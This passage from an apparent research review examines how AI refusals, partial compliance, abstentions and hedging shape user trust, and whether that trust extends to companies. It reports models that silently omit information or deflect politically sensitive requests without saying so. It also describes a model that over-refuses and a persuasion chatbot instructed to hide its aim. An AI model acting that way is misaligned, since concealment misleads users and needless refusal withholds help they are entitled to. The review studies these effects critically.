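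Regular chatbot users may come to see partial compliance differently. One of Tang and colleagues' interviewees said that "soft" refusals, which steer the conversation to another topic, can feel gentler to newcomers. With experience, this person had learned to recognise the standard phrases inside friendly paragraphs, and called these refusals "camouflaged". The soft refusals made it harder to tell what was happening and spoiled the chatbot's voice, which the user relied on for support. The user had come to prefer hard refusals because they were easy to identify.

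That is one person's account, and steering someone to another topic isn't quite the same as giving a vague answer. But it suggests that a style people like in a single exchange could make them trust everything the system writes less once they learn to recognise it. They would then have to check every ordinary answer for signs that something was left out.

### When the hidden limit is political

Models can use the same technique for purposes other than safety. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models from Chinese developers with requests for help with lawful, non-violent political activity. The requests varied in whether they involved organising other people, whether they supported or opposed the government, and whether they concerned China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place.

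In English, the models explicitly refused 86% of the requests about China, compared with 24% of otherwise identical requests about a foreign country. They also refused more often when asked to organise people than when asked to express an opinion, even when the activity supported the government.

When the researchers repeated the experiment in Chinese, the models often avoided helping without refusing outright, for example by directing the user to official channels or giving a heavily qualified reply. These deflections made up 23% of the political answers in Chinese but only 2% in English. The Chinese figure comes from preliminary coding by two AI reviewers, so it could change.

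Liu and colleagues point out that a count of explicit refusals would miss these cases and make the models look more helpful than they were. Similarly, a user who asks for help organising a petition and gets general remarks about citizens' rights may not realise that the model would have given practical advice about a petition in Canada.

Deflection differs in important ways from the partial compliance that Zheng and colleagues tested. Some deflections are conspicuous, and a user in China may recognise them from long experience of censorship. Liu and colleagues did not ask users what they noticed, and their experiment can't show whether regulation, training data or developers' caution produced the pattern. But a user who gets a vague answer can't tell from the text alone whether the omitted information was dangerous, politically unwelcome or not something the model had learned.

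### For and against partial compliance

The main argument for partial compliance is that the reason for a request is rarely clear. Many questions about chemicals, network security or personal records come from people with ordinary reasons, and refusing means treating them all as suspects. A general answer gives these people something useful without providing the details that would most help someone cause harm. It also gives them less reason to switch to a model with weaker safeguards.

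Tact is another argument for giving a general answer instead of openly refusing. Zheng and colleagues note that people do something similar with one another when an open refusal would strain a relationship. A colleague who doesn't want to share a confidential figure may talk about general trends, and few people would call that a serious deception. But the listener usually has clues that something is being withheld, such as a pause or knowledge of the colleague's position, while a chatbot's user sees only fluent text that looks like every other answer.

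Partial compliance is hardest to justify when the missing information matters. In the pharmacy example, a customer who gets only general information about ibuprofen may reasonably conclude that it is safe to take with lisinopril, and could come to harm even if everything in the answer is true. An explicit refusal would have been more annoying, but the customer would have known to ask someone else.

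Concealment also prevents users from learning what the system can do, which makes it harder for them to judge how much to trust it. After a vague answer, they may wrongly conclude that the chatbot wasn't able to answer fully, or overestimate how complete its answers are. Users also can't challenge a rule they don't know about, even if the chatbot applied it to them by mistake.

These objections matter more for some subjects than others. A vague answer to a request for classic jokes does little harm, but a vague answer about a drug interaction could be dangerous. A model could therefore omit minor details without comment but disclose any omission that might affect a decision. However, a model that can't identify a user's motive may not know what the user plans to do with the answer either.

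A chatbot may be able to keep much of the benefit while being open about what it leaves out. The pharmacy's chatbot could describe ibuprofen's common uses, then add, "I haven't covered whether you can take it with lisinopril, because I'm not allowed to advise on combining medicines. A pharmacist can tell you." The customer would get the same general information as in the vague answer, along with a warning about what is missing.

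Zheng and colleagues tested redirections, which acknowledged a limit, declined the request and offered something related. They didn't test partial answers with a sentence about what was left out. The closest evidence is from Pasch, who found that responses that raised an ethical concern and then attempted the task did far better than refusals. But some of those responses may have given users everything they wanted, so they weren't necessarily partial answers. A direct test would give people the same partial answer with and without a sentence about the omission, then measure how much they liked it and whether they looked for the missing information.

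Current models rarely use partial compliance as Zheng and colleagues define it. Across the nine models they examined, it was the least common way of withholding help in response to harmful motives. The reward models they tested, which score responses during training, often ranked it last. Zheng and colleagues see this as a mismatch with users' preferences that developers should correct. But training a model on those preferences, without also checking that it is open about its limits, could reward it for hiding them.

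### OpenAI's safe completions

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes safe completion, a middle way between answering and refusing that OpenAI developed and used to train GPT-5. Earlier models learned to decide whether a request was acceptable and then either answer or refuse. The new training focuses on whether the response itself would be harmful.

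The model first learns to choose between three kinds of response. It answers harmless questions fully, gives high-level guidance when only the details are dangerous, and otherwise declines with a brief reason and an alternative. A second stage of training then scores each response for helpfulness (*h*) and safety (*s*), both between 0 and 1, and multiplies them to get the reward:

*r* = *h* × *s*

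If a complete answer to a risky question scores 1 for helpfulness but 0.2 for safety, its reward is 0.2. A general answer that scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety gets a reward of 0.6. An unexplained refusal may be perfectly safe, but if it scores 0 for helpfulness, its reward is 0. Training on this reward therefore discourages both dangerous detail and unexplained refusals.

Human reviewers compared how GPT-5 Thinking and the older, refusal-trained o3 responded to 2,000 ChatGPT prompts about illicit behaviour, some of them harmless. They found GPT-5 Thinking more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3 more helpful in 32%; the rest were ties. They judged 90% of GPT-5 Thinking's responses safe, compared with 85% of o3's.

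GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways, so Yuan and colleagues also trained two versions of a smaller model that were meant to differ only in their safety training. Reviewers preferred the safe-completion version for helpfulness by 53% to 30%, and the two versions were similarly safe. This comparison is better evidence that the training method caused the preference. But the reviewers judged responses to other people's prompts, and the study did not measure whether they trusted the model or noticed what it had left out.

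A model using safe completion can tell the user what it is withholding. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a user asks for technical details of a system for igniting fireworks from a distance. GPT-5 declines, lists the kinds of detail it won't provide and explains that they could enable harm. It then recommends the relevant safety standards and the manufacturer's data, and offers to draft questions for the supplier, so the user knows where a legitimate professional could find the missing details.

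The reward encourages this openness but doesn't guarantee it. A response can earn a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked, or indirectly through good alternatives and "transparent, well-reasoned refusals". A general answer that silently omits the dangerous details might score well for doing what the user asked, and the formula itself doesn't subtract points for failing to mention the omission. Yuan and colleagues don't report how often GPT-5's safe completions disclose what they leave out, a figure that would show how far these completions differ from partial compliance.

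OpenAI also takes this approach in the Model Spec, its published rules for its models. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) tells models to follow instructions except in specific categories that "require refusal or safe completion". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, a March 2026 post, presents the document as a public framework for how its models should behave.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) instead proposes a way to steer a model's responses towards explanations and constructive alternatives while keeping the refusal explicit. Under this approach, the pharmacy's chatbot would still tell the customer that it won't advise on combining the two medicines, but it would also help them find someone who can.

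## Does declining some questions make the other answers more believable?

A system that declines to answer when it is unsure should be right more often when it does answer, so an occasional "I don't know" could be a reason to trust its other answers more. In a 2026 experiment with 599 people, a chatbot's abstentions did not increase trust in its other answers. But the abstentions were unrelated to the chatbot's errors, so its other answers were no more accurate, and participants had no good reason to trust them more. Experiments with text-labelling software and news headlines come closer to showing how people respond when a limit is informative.

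### When the inference holds

Suppose a chatbot would get a share *q* of questions right if it answered all of them. It declines a share *f* of the questions it would get right and a share *h* of those it would get wrong. The right answers it gives then make up *q*(1 − *f*) of all questions, and the wrong answers it gives make up (1 − *q*)(1 − *h*). Its accuracy among the answers it gives is therefore:

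*q*(1 − *f*) / [*q*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *q*)(1 − *h*)]

This is higher than *q* only if *h* is larger than *f*, meaning that the chatbot declines a larger share of the questions it would get wrong than of those it would get right. Abstentions that meet this condition are informative limits. The table applies the formula to a chatbot that would get 80 of 100 questions right.

| What the chatbot declines | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Accuracy among answers given |
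|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| 10 it would get right, 15 it would get wrong | 70 | 5 | 93% |
| 25 at random | 60 | 15 | 80% |
| 25 it would get right | 55 | 20 | 73% |

In the second row, the chance that an answer is wrong falls from 1 in 5 to 1 in 15. In the third, the chatbot declines just as often but the risk stays the same, so users lose 25 answers without getting more reliable ones. The last row could result from a policy refusal. If the pharmacy's chatbot were most accurate on drug interactions, a rule against discussing them would remove mostly right answers, and the remaining answers would be less accurate on average than the full set.

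A customer can't tell these cases apart by counting refusals, because the chatbot declines a quarter of the questions in all three. Frequent refusals may also mean that a chatbot knows little. Suppose a weaker chatbot would get only 60 of 100 questions right if it answered them all. It declines 5 of the questions it would get right and 20 of the 40 it would get wrong. This raises its accuracy from 60% to 73% (55 of the 75 answers it gives), but its answers are still less reliable than the first chatbot's when that chatbot declines nothing.

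Some models' abstentions do seem to carry information. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that GPT-4o's calibrated confidence predicted whether it would abstain far better than the question's difficulty did. GPT-4o abstained about half the time when its confidence was around 77%, and an extra 10 percentage points of confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points.

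A method that works on one kind of question may not work on another. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) tested a separate program that decides whether to show an answer from the model Qwen3-14B. On trivia questions, the program showed more answers than a simpler confidence filter did, and a smaller share of them were wrong. The paper does not treat this as evidence of reliable abstention across datasets. Someone who has learned from trivia questions to trust a chatbot's decisions about when to answer may therefore be wrong to trust them on questions about medicines.

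### An experiment with two or four abstentions

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, tested whether people find an AI's answers more believable when it declines other questions. They took 36 questions from TruthfulQA, a collection that covers many popular misconceptions, such as the beliefs that cracking your knuckles is harmful and that you should wash chicken before cooking it. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a true answer and a believable false answer to each question.

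The 599 participants, all in the United States, each saw 18 questions. One group got answers to all of them. The system declined 2 questions in two other groups and 4 in another two. When it declined, it either gave no reason ("I'm unable to answer that question") or added that it had found conflicting information or too little relevant information. Nahar and colleagues call these responses refusals, but the responses are closer to abstentions than to policy refusals.

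Participants rated how accurate each answer seemed and how satisfied they were with each response, from 1 to 5.

| Group | Accuracy: true answers | Accuracy: false answers | Satisfaction: true answers | Satisfaction: false answers | Satisfaction: abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abstentions | 3.98 | 3.06 | 3.78 | 2.97 | – |
| Two, unexplained | 3.86 | 3.06 | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 |
| Two, explained | 3.89 | 3.05 | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 |
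| Four, unexplained | 3.92 | 3.11 | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 |
| Four, explained | 3.91 | 3.16 | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 |

Abstentions did not make the other answers seem more accurate (p = .791). The margin of error for a comparison between two groups was about 0.18 points, so the experiment could have missed a small effect but probably not a large one. Participants thought the system was about 46 percentage points less confident when it abstained than when it answered, but did not think it was any more confident in the answers it gave. They seem to have read each abstention as doubt about a single question, not as a sign that the system held its answers to a higher standard.

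Overall opinions of the system did not differ between the groups either (p = .698). This measure combined 13 ratings, including competence, trustworthiness, usefulness and whether participants intended to use the system in future.

Participants were nevertheless much less satisfied with abstentions than with false answers, although they rated false answers as less accurate than true ones. The false answers scored about 3 out of 5 for accuracy, so many participants probably thought they might be right, and an answer that might be right is more useful than none. The finding therefore doesn't show that people prefer an answer they know to be false. When Nahar and colleagues asked directly whether people would rather get some answer from an AI system than no answer, the average response was close to the middle of the scale.

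When the system abstained twice, giving a reason raised satisfaction with the abstentions from 1.23 to 1.91. When it abstained four times, the increase from 1.24 to 1.41 was not statistically significant. Participants who saw four abstentions had read each of the two reasons twice by the end of the session, which may have made the reasons look like stock phrases. A reason specific to the question might have stayed effective for longer, but the experiment did not include one.

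Two abstentions slightly lowered average satisfaction across all 18 responses, even when they came with reasons (3.21 versus 3.38, p = .049). Nahar and colleagues warn that developers who train models on ratings like these could teach the models to guess.

### Why the test could not find a justified gain in trust

In every group, half of the answers given were false, so *f* and *h* in the formula were equal. The group with no abstentions saw 9 true and 9 false answers, the groups with two abstentions saw 8 of each, and the groups with four saw 7 of each. A participant who believed the other answers more because the system sometimes declined would have been mistaken.

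Participants may have avoided it for at least two reasons. They may never have considered what an abstention implied about the other answers. Or they may have expected a cautious system to be more accurate, then changed their minds after noticing enough false answers. They could tell true answers from false ones to some extent, and a system that declines a question about chewing gum and then gets an easier one wrong doesn't seem to be declining the questions it is most likely to get wrong. The results fit both explanations, so they can't show how people would respond to a system that abstained mostly when it would have been wrong.

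The random order of the questions also diluted any effect of the abstentions. On average, participants with two abstentions had already rated about a third of their answers before they saw the first one, and those with four had rated about a fifth. Nahar and colleagues could not test whether an abstention changed how people rated the answers that came after it.

Real systems can also decline far more often than this. Nahar and colleagues cite a test in which a version of Llama 3.1 had the lowest rate of false answers among the questions it attempted. But it wrongly declined 57% of the questions that had an answer, so often that users wouldn't need a subtle inference to judge it.

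### Who dislikes abstentions most

Nahar and colleagues also measured participants' need for cognitive closure, which is how much a person wants definite answers and dislikes ambiguity. Participants rated how well six statements described them, such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain."

People with a high need for closure were about 1.9 points less satisfied with abstentions than with answers, much the same gap as for everyone else. But they differed in their opinion of the system as a whole. People one standard deviation above the average in need for closure rated the system that never abstained 0.41 points higher than the systems that did (p = .003). People with an average or low need for closure showed no significant preference.

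The same people were slightly worse at telling true answers from false ones. They rated true answers 0.72 points more accurate than false ones, compared with 0.93 points among people with a low need for closure. So those who most preferred a system that always answers were somewhat more likely to be misled by it. The differences are modest, and need for closure may not be the cause, since the researchers could only measure it, not assign it. But the differences are a reason not to remove abstentions just because some users complain.

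### Abstentions that matched the errors

In an earlier experiment, software abstained on exactly the cases where it might otherwise have been wrong. In *Know What Not To Know*, Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues (2023) asked people in the United Kingdom to decide whether short phrases described a laptop or a jacket. Software suggested labels, which were always correct for the 20 clear phrases. Ten other phrases were ambiguous, such as a request only for quality, whatever the brand. For these, one group saw correct suggestions, another saw wrong ones, and a third saw none, having learned that the software could not always reach a decision.

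| Software's behaviour on ambiguous phrases | Participants' accuracy on those phrases | Perceived competence (1 to 7) | Perceived trustworthiness (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct suggestion | 76% | 5.75 | 5.78 |
| Abstained | 69% | 5.58 | 5.72 |
| Wrong suggestion | 42% | 5.75 | 5.88 |

Participants rated software that abstained and software that gave wrong suggestions as equally competent and trustworthy, even though the first was right every time it made a suggestion and the second was right two-thirds of the time. Papenmeier and colleagues see this as a point in favor of abstention, because abstaining prevented many errors without hurting the software's reputation. The equal ratings are also evidence that abstention earned no credit, even when it was informative and came with an explanation.

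With only 108 participants in three groups, the study could have missed a moderate difference. It also gave people little opportunity to use the inference, because the remaining suggestions were for phrases anyone could label, and participants didn't need to trust the software to know those were right. Nobody told participants the correct labels for the ambiguous phrases, so the group with wrong suggestions had no way to discover how bad the suggestions were. About half of that group said the suggestions had not influenced them, although their accuracy suggests otherwise.

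Abstention may affect the questions a system declines more than the ones it answers. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians descriptions of patients admitted to hospital with severe breathing problems. An AI system estimated how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. For some clinicians, it withheld all of its wrong estimates and a few right ones, and displayed a message saying that it deferred to them.

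Clinicians working alone made the right treatment decision 62% of the time in these difficult cases. Seeing wrong estimates lowered that to 50%, and withholding those estimates recovered only part of the loss. Clinicians who saw that the system had deferred were more likely to leave a condition untreated than clinicians working without AI. They may have taken a withheld pneumonia estimate as a sign that the patient didn't have pneumonia, although they had all confirmed that the system could defer whether or not it predicted that the condition was present. The main analysis covers only the withheld estimates, so it doesn't show whether clinicians put more trust in the estimates they still saw.

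The effect can also be helpful. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), which used wildlife conservation data, found that people judged cases more accurately when they were told that an AI system had deferred to them but not what it had predicted. In both experiments, people who knew that a system had declined acted differently from people who had no such system.

### The implied truth effect

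The best evidence that marking some items can raise belief in the rest comes from news headlines. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) studied what happens when a social media site puts warnings on some false stories but can't check them all. A reader who sees a headline without a warning may think that nobody has checked it, or that somebody checked it and found it true. If the reader gives any weight to the second possibility, the lack of a warning should make the headline more believable.

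This is the same calculation as for abstention. Fact-checkers who never make mistakes put warnings on no true headlines (*f* = 0) and on a share *h* of the false ones. If half of all headlines are true and checkers mark half of the false ones, the chance that an unmarked headline is true rises from 50% to 67%.

The first experiment used those proportions. It had 5,271 participants in the United States, who each rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. In one group, 6 of the false headlines carried the warning "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". On a scale from 0 to 1, the warning lowered the rating of the false headlines that carried it from 0.220 to 0.187. It also raised the rating of unmarked headlines, from 0.220 to 0.229 for false ones and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true ones.

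The increase was real but tiny compared with the actual change in the odds. Many participants may not have noticed or understood the warnings. Of those asked, 21.5% thought that unmarked headlines had been checked and verified.

The second experiment used a conspicuous red stamp. The 1,568 participants learned in advance that fact-checkers had examined three-quarters of the headlines, then decided which ones they would consider sharing. One group saw "FALSE" stamped on three-quarters of the false headlines. Another also saw "TRUE" stamped on three-quarters of the true ones.

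| Headline | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unstamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, unstamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, stamped | – | – | 46.0% |

When only false headlines carried stamps, people were more willing to share unstamped false headlines. Adding "TRUE" stamps slightly reversed this effect, because a missing stamp then meant that nobody had checked the headline. The share of participants who thought unstamped headlines had been verified fell from 38.3% to 16.0%.

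Participants who trusted unstamped headlines more were being reasonable. In the group that saw only "FALSE" stamps, 16 of the 20 unstamped headlines were true, compared with 16 of 32 in the group without stamps. But these participants also trusted the 4 unstamped false headlines more. Any informative limit has this side effect, because it makes the unmarked answers more reliable on average, and people who correctly infer this will also find the remaining errors more convincing.

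### Which case does AI hedging resemble?

Headlines come from many publishers, so readers can infer little about the others from a warning on one. A chatbot's answers all come from the same system. When it abstains or hedges, users may trust its other answers more because it seems careful, or less because it seems less capable than they thought. These effects could cancel out, which may partly explain why Nahar and colleagues found no difference.

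Kim and colleagues' experiment suggests that the second conclusion can outweigh the first. First-person hedges on some medical answers also helped people catch errors in the unhedged ones, which is the reverse of an implied truth effect. Impersonal hedges did not help in this way, and neither wording made the unhedged answers more believable. However, these hedges were also random.

Marking words within an answer seems closer to the headline case, if Villavicencio and colleagues are right that colouring some words reassured people about the rest. A coloured word draws attention to one part of the answer, not to the speaker as "I'm not sure" does.

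Confidence ratings could have a similar effect by changing how carefully people check answers. Several of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed wanted to use a rating to decide when to check an answer, and one said it would show "how much research I should put in myself". That is a sensible way to use limited time, but people would then tend to miss errors in highly rated answers, as happened with Sah and colleagues' confident advisers.

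Another difference is that fact-checkers are independent of the publisher, so they can catch a mistake that the publisher believes. A chatbot has to flag its own answers, and it may state a popular misconception it has learned with full confidence. The lack of a warning from a chatbot is therefore weaker evidence that a claim is accurate than the lack of a warning from a fact-checker. This comparison doesn't apply to standing disclaimers, because they cover every answer.

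### A test with financial advice

No experiment seems to have repeated Pennycook and colleagues' design with a chatbot, marking only some of its wrong answers and measuring belief in the rest. The closest test with AI advice is *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026). Participants made a series of personal finance decisions. An AI system advised one group on every decision. It abstained on some decisions for the other group, who learned that it was designed to advise selectively. The abstentions were actually random and the advice was equally good in both groups, so any difference came from how people reacted to the policy.

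When the system sometimes abstained, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted more of its advice, while others tended to accept less.

Wolczynski and colleagues propose that mental effort explains the difference between the two groups. They suggest that people who trust their own judgement have to weigh every recommendation against it and grow tired of doing so. Among participants who felt expert, acceptance declined over repeated decisions even though the advice was always appropriate, and abstention reduced the decline. Abstention brought no such relief to people who felt less expert, because it left them alone with a decision they found hard. If people had instead concluded that a selective adviser must be more accurate, both groups should have accepted more, since both had learned of the same policy.

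People may also accept a recommendation because there are fewer to consider, without believing it is any more likely to be right. An exploratory analysis found that the people who felt expert made more accurate decisions with the selective system. But because the advice was never bad, the experiment can't show whether they would have accepted bad advice more readily too.

Participants never found out whether they or the system had been right, as is common with financial and medical decisions, so they could not learn whether the abstentions were informative.

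An operator could state the accuracy directly so that users don't have to infer it. Nahar and colleagues suggest that specialised systems with a fixed threshold for answering should tell users about it. The pharmacy's chatbot could add how often its answers are right: "I answer only when I find a clear match in our drug reference. About 93 in 100 of the answers I give are correct." The pharmacy could support that figure without knowing *q*, *f* or *h*, by asking a pharmacist to check a random sample of the chatbot's answers.

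## Does trust in a cautious AI model carry over to the company behind it?

Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot tells a customer that it gave the wrong dose of ibuprofen and corrects it. This impresses the customer, who now also believes the pharmacy's promise never to share chatbot conversations with insurers. The correction had nothing to do with insurers, but trust in the chatbot may have raised trust in the company. Research on websites and first impressions suggests that this can happen. Experiments with AI systems offer only indirect evidence, and in the most relevant one, people blamed the organisation behind the chatbot rather than giving it credit.

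### From an admitted error to a company's promise

To get from the correction to the promise, the customer has to make three inferences, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Inference | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The chatbot admitted an error, so it is honest. | The share of its errors that it admits, including errors users would never have noticed |
| The chatbot is honest, so the company is honest. | What the company does when honesty would cost it money or embarrass it |
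| The company is honest, so its claims are true. | A check of each claim, such as data records for privacy, test results for safety and studies of users for benefits |

One admission of error is weak evidence that a chatbot is honest, because the customer doesn't see the errors it leaves uncorrected. To a customer who has seen one correction, a chatbot that corrects 1 error in 20 looks the same as one that corrects 19 in 20.

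A chatbot's admission of error is even weaker evidence about the company. The pharmacy may have bought its model from a developer that also sells it to competing pharmacies, so careful and careless pharmacies could have equally candid chatbots. Suppose half of all pharmacies keep their privacy promises, and 80% of pharmacy chatbots admit errors whether or not the pharmacy keeps its promises. After seeing an admission, the customer should still think there is a 50% chance that this pharmacy keeps its promises. The admission should raise that estimate only if chatbots admit errors more often at pharmacies that keep their promises. If 80% of the chatbots at those pharmacies admitted errors, compared with 60% at other pharmacies, the chance would rise only to 57%.

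An honest company can also be wrong. It might sincerely promise privacy and then lose its customers' data to hackers, or believe its product has a health benefit when it doesn't.

A pharmacy chatbot's candour about a medical fact is no evidence of how the pharmacy handles data. Asking the chatbot wouldn't help much either. It can repeat information about the privacy policy from its training data or the pharmacy's instructions, but it normally can't check what the pharmacy does with the conversations.

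### Trust transfer and halo effects

People who trust a cautious AI model may also trust the company behind it more. Trust transfer occurs when trust in one thing raises trust in another linked to it. Stewart (2003), in *Trust Transfer on the World Wide Web*, studied this when online shopping was new and many people were wary of unfamiliar sites. In an experiment, a link from one website to another made the two organisations seem more similar and more likely to have a business relationship. Both perceptions increased trust in the linked site. A picture of a building, which suggested that the company had a physical shop, also made people more willing to buy from the site.

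If chatbots work the same way, trust should transfer most easily when the chatbot and the company seem closely connected, for example by sharing a name. The pharmacy would then gain more from its chatbot's politeness than the developer would. Later research on links found that they helped the less reputable organisation but harmed the more reputable one. A likeable chatbot might improve opinions of a distrusted company, but the company's reputation might also make people trust the chatbot less.

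The halo effect is a related bias, in which a good overall impression of someone raises ratings of their separate qualities. Edward Thorndike named it in 1920, after finding that army officers who rated a subordinate highly for one quality, such as physique, tended to rate him highly for others, such as intelligence and character. In a 1977 experiment, Nisbett and Wilson showed students an interview in which the same teacher behaved either warmly or coldly. Students who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent more appealing, and did not realise that liking him had influenced these ratings.

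A halo effect could make a chatbot that apologises gracefully seem more accurate, and trust transfer could then extend the good impression to the pharmacy that uses it. Nisbett and Wilson's result also means that customers' own answers are a poor guide to whether the chatbot's manner influenced them.

### How far a visible feature affects trust

*How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether visible features of an AI assistant change people's wider opinion of it. In July 2026, 270 Reddit users in the United States installed a browser extension that displayed an assistant beside a discussion of COVID-19 vaccines. The assistant only summarised the post for some participants, while for others it also tagged the topic and checked facts. About half the participants also saw a panel explaining why the assistant had produced its output.

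People noticed the extra functions and rated the assistant as more versatile. But neither the functions nor the explanation reliably changed how intelligent or humanlike the assistant seemed, or any of the three kinds of trust that Mao and colleagues measured. The table gives standardised coefficients, where 0 means no relationship.

| Kind of trust | Effect of showing three functions | Effect of showing an explanation | Association with perceived intelligence | Further association with seeming humanlike |
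|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | .11 | .03 | .65* | .02 |
| Integrity | .09 | .10 | .49* | .07 |
| Benevolence | .04 | .15 | .36* | .34* |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant result. The effect of the explanation on benevolence would have been significant if tested alone (p = .021), but it was not significant after correction for the number of effects tested.

The last two columns show correlations between ratings from the same survey. People who found the assistant intelligent also tended to see it as honest and well-meaning. A halo effect would produce this pattern, but they may also have rated everything higher because they liked the assistant, or AI in general. The experiment provides no good evidence that making an assistant look more capable makes it seem more trustworthy, though readers might have concluded this from a survey alone.

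The study could have missed small effects. With about 135 people on each side of a comparison, it had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a third of a standard deviation. It also tested signs of an assistant's abilities rather than admissions of its limits, and it measured trust only in the assistant, not in Reddit or the assistant's maker. Still, a feature that doesn't change trust in the assistant is unlikely to change trust in the company by that route.

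Participants rated the assistant lowest for benevolence, at 4.14 out of 7, compared with 4.81 for integrity and 5.40 for ability. One of the benevolence items asked whether the assistant had the participant's best interests in mind, which for a commercial product is partly a question about the company.

### When people learn a chatbot's purpose

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) measured opinions of the organisation behind a chatbot. In July 2026, 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom each had a short conversation with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The study presented the conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. The chatbot's instructions were to persuade people with facts and evidence, and not to reveal that goal.

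One group saw no disclosure, and a second saw a prominent label identifying the chatbot as an AI. A third saw the same label along with the chatbot's aim and instructions, including the instruction to hide the aim. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

Support rose by 12.6 points with no disclosure, 13.1 with the label alone and 6.3 with the aim and instructions. The label probably made no difference because, even without it, 98% of participants recognised that they had been talking to an AI chatbot. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system, but this rule doesn't require them to disclose the system's aim.

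People who learned the chatbot's aim and instructions also thought less of the campaign, while the label alone had no such effect. On seven-point scales, they rated its methods 0.34 points less acceptable than people who saw only the label did, and supported penalties against it 0.35 points more strongly. The penalty scale included a statement that an organisation using this approach is untrustworthy.

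This isn't quite trust transfer from a chatbot to an organisation. All three groups talked to the same chatbot, which had no information about what they had seen, so its behaviour doesn't explain the lower opinion of the campaign. Participants had learned that the campaign had told a chatbot to persuade them and to hide that it was doing so. Their opinion of the chatbot fell too, by about 5 points on a 100-point scale of warmth. They seem to have judged both by what the campaign had done. A company's own conduct is the right kind of evidence for judging it, and the pharmacy's customer lacks that evidence.

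The disclosure also appeared on the survey page, not in a message from the chatbot or the campaign. A campaign that openly stated its aim might earn some credit for honesty, which could offset part of the penalty. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr leave open when people's reactions carry over to the actors behind a message. The instruction to conceal the aim may have caused most of the disapproval, but their experiment can't separate its effect from that of the aim itself.

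### Disclosed conflicts of interest

Research on human advisers is less encouraging about disclosure. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that when advisers disclosed a conflict of interest, clients generally discounted the advice less than they should have, and advisers sometimes gave more biased advice.

In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore later tested two reasons why advisers might do this. One is strategic exaggeration, in which advisers inflate their advice because they expect clients to discount it. The other is moral licensing, in which advisers feel that having warned the client entitles them to pursue their own interests.

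The researchers gave the persuasive chatbot the same instructions in every group, so it could not react in either way. A real campaign could respond to a disclosure rule by writing more aggressive instructions. A company that has warned users about its model's errors might likewise feel freer to advertise the model for risky uses, but this is speculation based on studies of individual advisers.

Not every experiment has found such harm. Cain and Banker review the debate in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (2020). They note that some researchers expect feedback, sanctions and professional norms to prevent the harm outside the laboratory. They answer that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. The chatbot experiment is open to a similar criticism. It quoted an instruction to hide the chatbot's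 goal, whereas a pharmacy would more likely write, "We may earn a commission on products our assistant recommends." People might discount advice much less after reading that.

A reputation might keep advisers honest. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy tested disclosure in a market where advisers with reputations to protect told clients about the value of jars of coins, and had a reason to exaggerate the value of one jar. They argue that mandatory disclosure can make the conflict of interest worse, and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. But companies lose customers over a broken promise only if someone discovers it. Clients can learn what a jar of coins is worth, while the pharmacy's customer may never find out whether an insurer saw the conversation.

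Disclosure can also lower trust without lowering reliance. Some studies have found that clients trusted the advice less after a disclosure but felt more pressure to follow it. That pressure may be weaker with a chatbot, which a customer can ignore without offending anyone.

### How to test whether humility transfers

Neither Mao and colleagues nor Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested whether changing a model's humility affects how much people believe its operator's claims. A direct test would randomly assign people to chatbots that gave the same answers, including the same errors. One chatbot would admit some of its errors unprompted, another would admit them only after a user pointed them out, and a third would never admit them. A fourth would be as warm as the first but admit nothing, to separate the effect of candour from that of warmth.

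Participants would then read several claims by the company about privacy, safety and benefits. For every chatbot, half the claims would be true and half false, so a chatbot's humility would be no evidence that a claim was true. If people who had used the humble chatbot believed the false claims more than other participants did, their trust would have carried over to the company without justification. Participants would also rate the answers, the chatbot and the company separately, to show how far any increase in trust extended.

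The researchers could test Stewart's explanation by varying whether the chatbot carried the operator's name, since trust should transfer more when the connection is obvious. They could also observe whether people entered sensitive health details and whether they opened the privacy policy first, because someone could rate the company no higher and still check its policy less often.

The experiment would need about 1,570 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation between them. An effect that small could still matter for a chatbot with millions of users.

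### When companies announce restraint

Companies also express their own limits when they announce that they will delay or withhold a model. Unlike a chatbot's modesty, these announcements describe the company's own actions. If accurate, they are evidence about its conduct, though not necessarily about its motives.

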